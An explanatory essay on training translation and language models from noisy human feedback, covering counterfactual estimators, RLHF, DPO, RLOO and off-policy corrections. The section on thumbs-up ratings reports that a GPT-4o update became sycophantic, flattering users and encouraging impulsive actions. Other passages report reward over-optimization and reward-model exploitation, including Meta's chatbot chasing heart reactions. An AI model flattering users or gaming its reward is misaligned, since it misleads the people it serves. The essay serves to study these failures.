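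Ratings with six or more levels worked as well as exact scores. Most harsh or generous raters reduced the gain only slightly, although the harshest cut it by up to 35%. Random noise did the most damage overall, and noise at the level of the real crowdworkers cut the gain by about 30%. Nguyen and colleagues called their method robust, but Kreutzer and colleagues cited the same experiments in 2020 as an illustration of "how badly" translation systems handle human-level noise. "Robust" seems the better description, because the system kept about 70% of its gain at that noise level.

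"Back to Basics" has a similar test for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores and compared RLOO with reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which samples several responses and trains on the one with the highest reward as if it were a correct answer. The noise lowered both methods' rewards, but RAFT's fell far more at the two higher noise levels.

If one response deserves a reward 3 points higher than another, and each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, the worse response gets the higher reward about a third of the time. RAFT then trains on the worse response at full weight. RLOO also makes wrong updates, but their size depends on the gap between the rewards. Since the noise averages zero and is independent of the response, it increases the variance of RLOO's updates without changing their average.

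That holds only for errors that cancel out. None of these tests covers systematic errors, such as customers rating a translation by how fast their parcel arrived, or a reward model that always scores long answers too highly. Training on more data of the same kind would only reinforce such errors.

### Annotators of language models

Most of the evidence on reliability from 2025 and 2026 goes against the argument Kreutzer and her co-authors made in 2020. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept only as extra information. Some preference datasets started out as ratings. UltraFeedback, for instance, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

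In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality using both comparisons and ratings. The rank correlation between each annotator and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, a difference that standardizing would remove. But standardizing would probably not have closed the gap between comparisons and ratings, because rank correlation is largely unaffected by how each person uses the scale.

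AI models, which are now often used in place of human judges, have the same tendency. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a test in which two AI judges assessed six responses to each of 300 situations. The judges agreed on which of two responses was better 88% of the time when they compared them directly, and 75% when they scored each one separately. About seven separate scores were as reliable as 1.6 comparisons, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The comparisons also matched human rankings somewhat better.

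Comparisons are still far from perfectly reliable. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), agreement among people choosing between two descriptions of a sound had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. The case for ratings now rests more on how much information they contain. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained on cardinal feedback, which includes how much better one response is than another, scored higher on preference benchmarks.

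Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot, and may do the same when judging a chatbot's answer to a moral question. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

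This complicates the 2018 remedy of removing inconsistent annotators. If their errors were random, removing them would leave the averages roughly unchanged. A shift of 13 points suggests that they lean in one direction, so filtering them out also changes whose views the model learns. Students judging translations at least have a source text to check against. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that annotators can be perfectly self-consistent while applying different standards. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

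### Thumbs-up for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that a GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI has not published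 an experiment that isolates their effect.

The star ratings on eBay were too noisy for the system to learn anything from them. But ChatGPT's users seem to have been consistent enough for the model to learn what they liked, which was partly flattery. A high alpha would not have revealed this problem, because alpha measures how much raters agree, and they can agree in liking flattery.

Kreutzer and colleagues had warned in 2020 that user feedback might be "adversarial, inappropriate, or not representative", and advised companies to store it and update their systems offline, where they can test a new version before release. OpenAI did test the update before releasing it, but one of the tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences from a small group of users, so it had the same weakness as the training signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's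 behavior was slightly off, but the company overruled them because users had reacted well.

### Back to translation's methods of evaluation

Kreutzer returned to the question of agreement in "Déjà Vu", her 2025 paper on evaluating multilingual models. Developers of these models increasingly use AI models to judge other models' outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues compared such judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users talk to two models and pick the better one. Four models judged 200 comparisons in each of 18 languages. Average alpha between judge and users ranged from 0.20 for Aya Expanse 32B, one of Cohere's own models, to 0.28 for GPT-4o, and no judge was best in every language.

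These figures are about as low as those for the students in 2018. They don't show whether the judges or the users were at fault, since a judge can't reliably agree with people who disagree with each other.

Users also found it harder to choose. In the six most common languages, the share of comparisons that ended in a tie rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that a simple choice may be too crude to capture small differences between models. The students had also struggled with small differences. Translation researchers have moved towards more detailed judgements, in which annotators mark and classify each error. The paper recommends that language model developers work out which differences matter to people and then design evaluations to capture them.

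## Learning from stored feedback

In 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Carolin Lawrence advised companies not to let their systems learn from users live, partly because ratings can be hostile or careless. Honest feedback can also mislead a system, for example if the system attributes a low score to the wrong word. If the system updates itself live, the next user sees the result. Kreutzer and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users had taught it to post abuse.

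In offline learning, the log only covers outputs that the deployed model, called the logging policy μ, showed to users. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 words, and the user sees one of them. This is usually the output to which the model gives the highest probability, because companies don't want to show customers worse translations on purpose. If a system always translates "lock" as "cerradura", the log may hold thousands of ratings for "cerradura" and none for "candado". In 2008, John Langford and colleagues showed that learning from logs without exploration is impossible in general.

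### Reweighting the log

If the deployed model picks its outputs at random and records their probabilities, a standard correction is inverse propensity scoring. It estimates the average reward that a new policy π would have earned:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\frac{\pi(y_t|x_t)}{\mu(y_t|x_t)}$$

T is the number of log entries and δ is the reward. Suppose the old model showed output A, with a reward of 0.5, 80% of the time and output B, with a reward of 1.0, 20% of the time. The average reward in the log is 0.6. A new policy that shows each output half of the time would average 0.75. The formula multiplies A's rewards by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the log's average to 0.75.

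For text, the weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the new policy makes every token of a 100-token output 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and that one output can outweigh the rest of the log.

Without exploration, μ is 1 for every output in the log, so the ratio reduces to π. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, called the result deterministic propensity matching (DPM):

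$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\pi(y_t|x_t)$$

This now gives the reward the new policy would receive if every output outside the log received zero reward, so it no longer estimates how good the policy is.

Lawrence and colleagues suggested that such logs still contain some exploration, because a system may translate the same word differently in different sentences. They tested this with simulated feedback on TED talks. Their best method gained 2.02 BLEU from a log without random sampling and 2.09 from a log with it, while tuning on reference translations gained 2.82. Random sampling hardly mattered here, but this was an older kind of translation system with only 12 adjustable weights, all shared by every sentence. A neural network with millions of parameters can fit the logged translations without learning anything about other possible translations.

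### Three outputs that all go up

Suppose a log holds three outputs, each for a different input, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. DPM is highest when the model gives all three a probability of 1. Training therefore makes all of them more likely, even the worst, and the policy with the highest DPM is an exact copy of the deployed model. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that inverse propensity scoring has the same flaw.

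One remedy is self-normalization, which divides by the total probability of the logged outputs:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_t \delta_t\,\pi(y_t|x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t|x_t)}$$

If the three outputs are equally likely, V̂ is 0.6 whether their probabilities are all 0.01 or all 1, so raising all three equally gains nothing. The derivative of V̂ with respect to one output's probability is (δ − V̂) divided by the sum of the three probabilities. It is positive for the first output, zero for the second and negative for the third.

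But self-normalization can also make the model drop decent outputs. The score reaches its maximum of 1.0 once the second and third outputs have zero probability, even if the first has a probability of only 0.001. The model then never produces the output with a reward of 0.6, and nothing controls which outputs get the freed probability.

Recomputing the total over the whole log at every step is also impractical for a neural model. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, computed it with an earlier copy of the model's parameters, and the 2020 paper recommends this version. However, the total is then a constant when the gradient is taken, so each update is DPM's update multiplied by a positive number. This changes the size of the step but not its direction, so the probabilities of all three outputs go up again.

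A reward baseline solves this. Subtracting the mean of 0.6 gives weights of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the first output becomes more likely and the third less likely. In online learning, the baseline's effect averages out, so it only reduces noise. A stored log comes from another policy, so the effect no longer averages out and the baseline changes what the model learns.

A baseline still can't tell the model what to produce in place of the third output. The doubly robust objective uses a reward model δ̂ for this:

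$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(\delta_t - \hat\delta(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\pi(y_t|x_t) + \sum_{y}\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi(y|x_t)\Big]$$

The sum on the right gives every possible output its predicted reward, and the first term replaces the prediction for the logged output with the real reward. In practice, the sum runs over a few sampled outputs. If the reward model predicts 0.7 for an alternative to the third output, which has a reward of 0.2, training moves probability from the third output to the alternative.

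In the TED experiment, self-normalization alone gained 0.67 BLEU. Adding a reward model raised the gain to 1.41, and tuning the reward model's influence raised it to 2.02. But without exploration, the method's only information about alternative translations comes from the reward model. At eBay, Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with star ratings it had not been trained on. Training raised the translation system's scores from this reward model but not its BLEU score, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults. RLHF researchers now call this problem reward over-optimization.

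The 2020 paper ends by recommending a reward model trained on human feedback, which is broadly the usual RLHF approach. Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues had already used this approach, and the paper cites both groups' work.

### Keeping the good outputs

A much simpler method is to keep the outputs with good feedback and train on them as if they were correct answers. The Heidelberg group called this bandit-to-supervised conversion. In the example above, it would keep the first output and discard the others.

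Lawrence and Riezler used this conversion as a baseline for a system that turns questions about maps into database queries. Nine people checked about 1,000 queries by marking short statements about them as right or wrong, which took an average of 16 seconds per query. Training on the 531 queries without errors raised the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.45 to 57.79, but the gain was not significant. DPM reached 58.04. The best method reached 58.44 by using the feedback on individual parts of each query, which let it learn from partly correct queries. On a simulated log of 22,765 queries, the conversion gained 5.77 points and DPM gained 4.35. Using feedback on parts again did best, gaining up to 6.96.

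"Back to Basics", by Ahmadian and colleagues, itself draws the link to language models, remarking that the trick behind methods like RAFT "is also known as bandit-to-supervised conversion". It cites 2018 work by Lawrence and Riezler and by Kreutzer for the conversion's success before RLHF. This is a bit generous, since the conversion was the baseline to beat in Lawrence and Riezler's work, and in Kreutzer's work at eBay it did just as well without the ratings. RAFT also differs in an important way from the older method, which filtered stored outputs, usually one per input. RAFT has the current model write several new outputs for each input and picks the best.

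Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the only fully offline method in their comparison. It trains the policy directly on stored pairs of a preferred output y₊ and a rejected one y₋, without a separate reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

This is the usual loss for reward models, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. At β = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41 if the preferred output becomes twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. It falls by the same amount if the preferred output becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In the second case, both have lost probability to outputs that nobody has judged, much as with self-normalization.

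These are the win rates on the same three tests as before:

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO scored highest on every test, but online training did not always beat DPO. On both HH tests, DPO outscored RAFT with two samples (37.7 and 58.4) and REINFORCE with one sample and a moving average (37.9 and 55.3).

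RLOO's success is compatible with Kreutzer and colleagues' advice to learn offline. They were warning against live updates from users, and RLOO learns from a reward model trained on people's stored comparisons. However, RLOO's success suggests that training on the stored outputs alone is a mistake, which was also the argument for the doubly robust objective.

### The same comparison in 23 languages

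Kreutzer was the fourth of six authors on a larger comparison, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024). Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, using DPO and RLOO with two samples. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. For each prompt, they machine-translated one Cohere model's English answer and had a stronger Cohere model answer in the target language. Despite the paper's title, a reward model rather than people judged all the answers. It chose the better answer for each of DPO's training pairs and scored RLOO's new outputs.

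The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the original Aya 23. Ties were possible, so a figure below 50% can still be an improvement.

| Training data | DPO, all 23 | RLOO, all 23 | DPO, English | RLOO, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 pairs | 43.3 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 43.8 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
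| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 53.0 |

RLOO did better than DPO on average with every dataset. Its largest lead was on the 18 languages missing from the five-language data, where it won 54.9% of comparisons and DPO won 43.3%. In English, DPO did better twice, but with only 200 test prompts those gaps could be due to chance.

The setup may have put DPO at a disadvantage. The reward model scored the direct answer higher than the translated one 91% of the time, so DPO trained mostly on one kind of contrast, between answers that other models had written. RLOO let Aya learn from its own mistakes. With more data, DPO narrowed its gap with RLOO from 10.6 points on five languages to 3.2 on the largest dataset. RLOO got worse after half an epoch on that dataset, possibly because it had begun to exploit errors in the reward model.

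### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has since tried learning from stored user feedback on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emojis that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot, though only about one answer in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model on a million logged answers to predict these "Love" reactions, counting every answer without a heart as a 0. Then they had a Llama model write four answers per prompt and trained it on the best one, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety.

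In a live test, the chatbot version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but it was less helpful. Heavy optimization also produced closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. So this feedback, unlike eBay's star ratings, was easy to predict, but it mostly measured a cheerful tone.

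Han and colleagues contrast their method with RLHF based on trained annotators. Their method closely matches the 2020 advice, with stored feedback, a reward model to score new outputs, and a test before general release. The training step is again a form of bandit-to-supervised conversion, but it uses the reward model instead of reweighting the log.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes offline training on a fixed set of user conversations but predicts "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users. Kreutzer and colleagues had warned against learning online in this way.

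### Stale samples

The older corrections are more visible in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the stored outputs are only minutes or hours old. Some answers take much longer to write than others, so waiting for the slowest leaves expensive hardware idle, as *COPC* (2026) points out. Asynchronous training keeps updating the model while answers are being written, so a finished answer comes from a slightly older version of the model. That version acts as the logging policy. Because it samples at random with known probabilities, inverse propensity scoring works here in principle.

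Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why bad outputs are the main danger. Each tenfold fall in an output's probability, such as from 1% to 0.1%, lowers its log-probability by another 2.3, and this can continue without limit. In online training, the model soon stops producing the bad output, so training stops penalizing it. If the output is stored, training keeps pushing its probability down until this damages the model. In their test on school mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE got much worse as the data became stale.

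Le Roux and colleagues solve this by multiplying the update for a bad output by π/μ, capped at 1. If the output's probability has dropped from 10% to 1% since the old model wrote it, the update shrinks to a tenth of its size. Updates for good outputs keep their full weight. In a log without exploration, where μ is 1, this rule combines two of the Heidelberg methods: it gives exactly DPM's update for bad outputs and reward-weighted supervised training for good ones. This connection follows from the formulas, but Le Roux and colleagues credit capped weights to general reinforcement learning and a paper on question answering.

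GSPO adjusts the weight for the length of the output, according to the overview in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). For 100 tokens, it takes the hundredth root, which turns the weight of 13,800 back into 1.1. Kreutzer and colleagues also adjusted probabilities for length in this way at eBay.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that for a broad class of updates, training on stale data leaves the best policy unchanged only if the update uses weights for whole outputs or combines a KL penalty with the right baseline. Once the policy is optimal, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every output, so subtracting the average leaves zero, whichever model wrote the output.

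They also show that lowering the baseline makes training more cautious about outputs the data hardly covers. For three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, lowering the baseline from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the weights to 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, so the model imitates more of the log. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes lowering the baseline as a way of imitating the older model more. At a baseline of zero, training again raises the probability of all three outputs, as in DPM.

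None of this shows that translation research was the source. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces capped weights to a 2008 paper by Edward Ionides and to general reinforcement learning. For importance weighting, Cao and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Doina Precup and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Nan Jiang and Lihong Li. Lawrence and colleagues had cited the same two papers in 2017, so the resemblance probably comes from shared sources.
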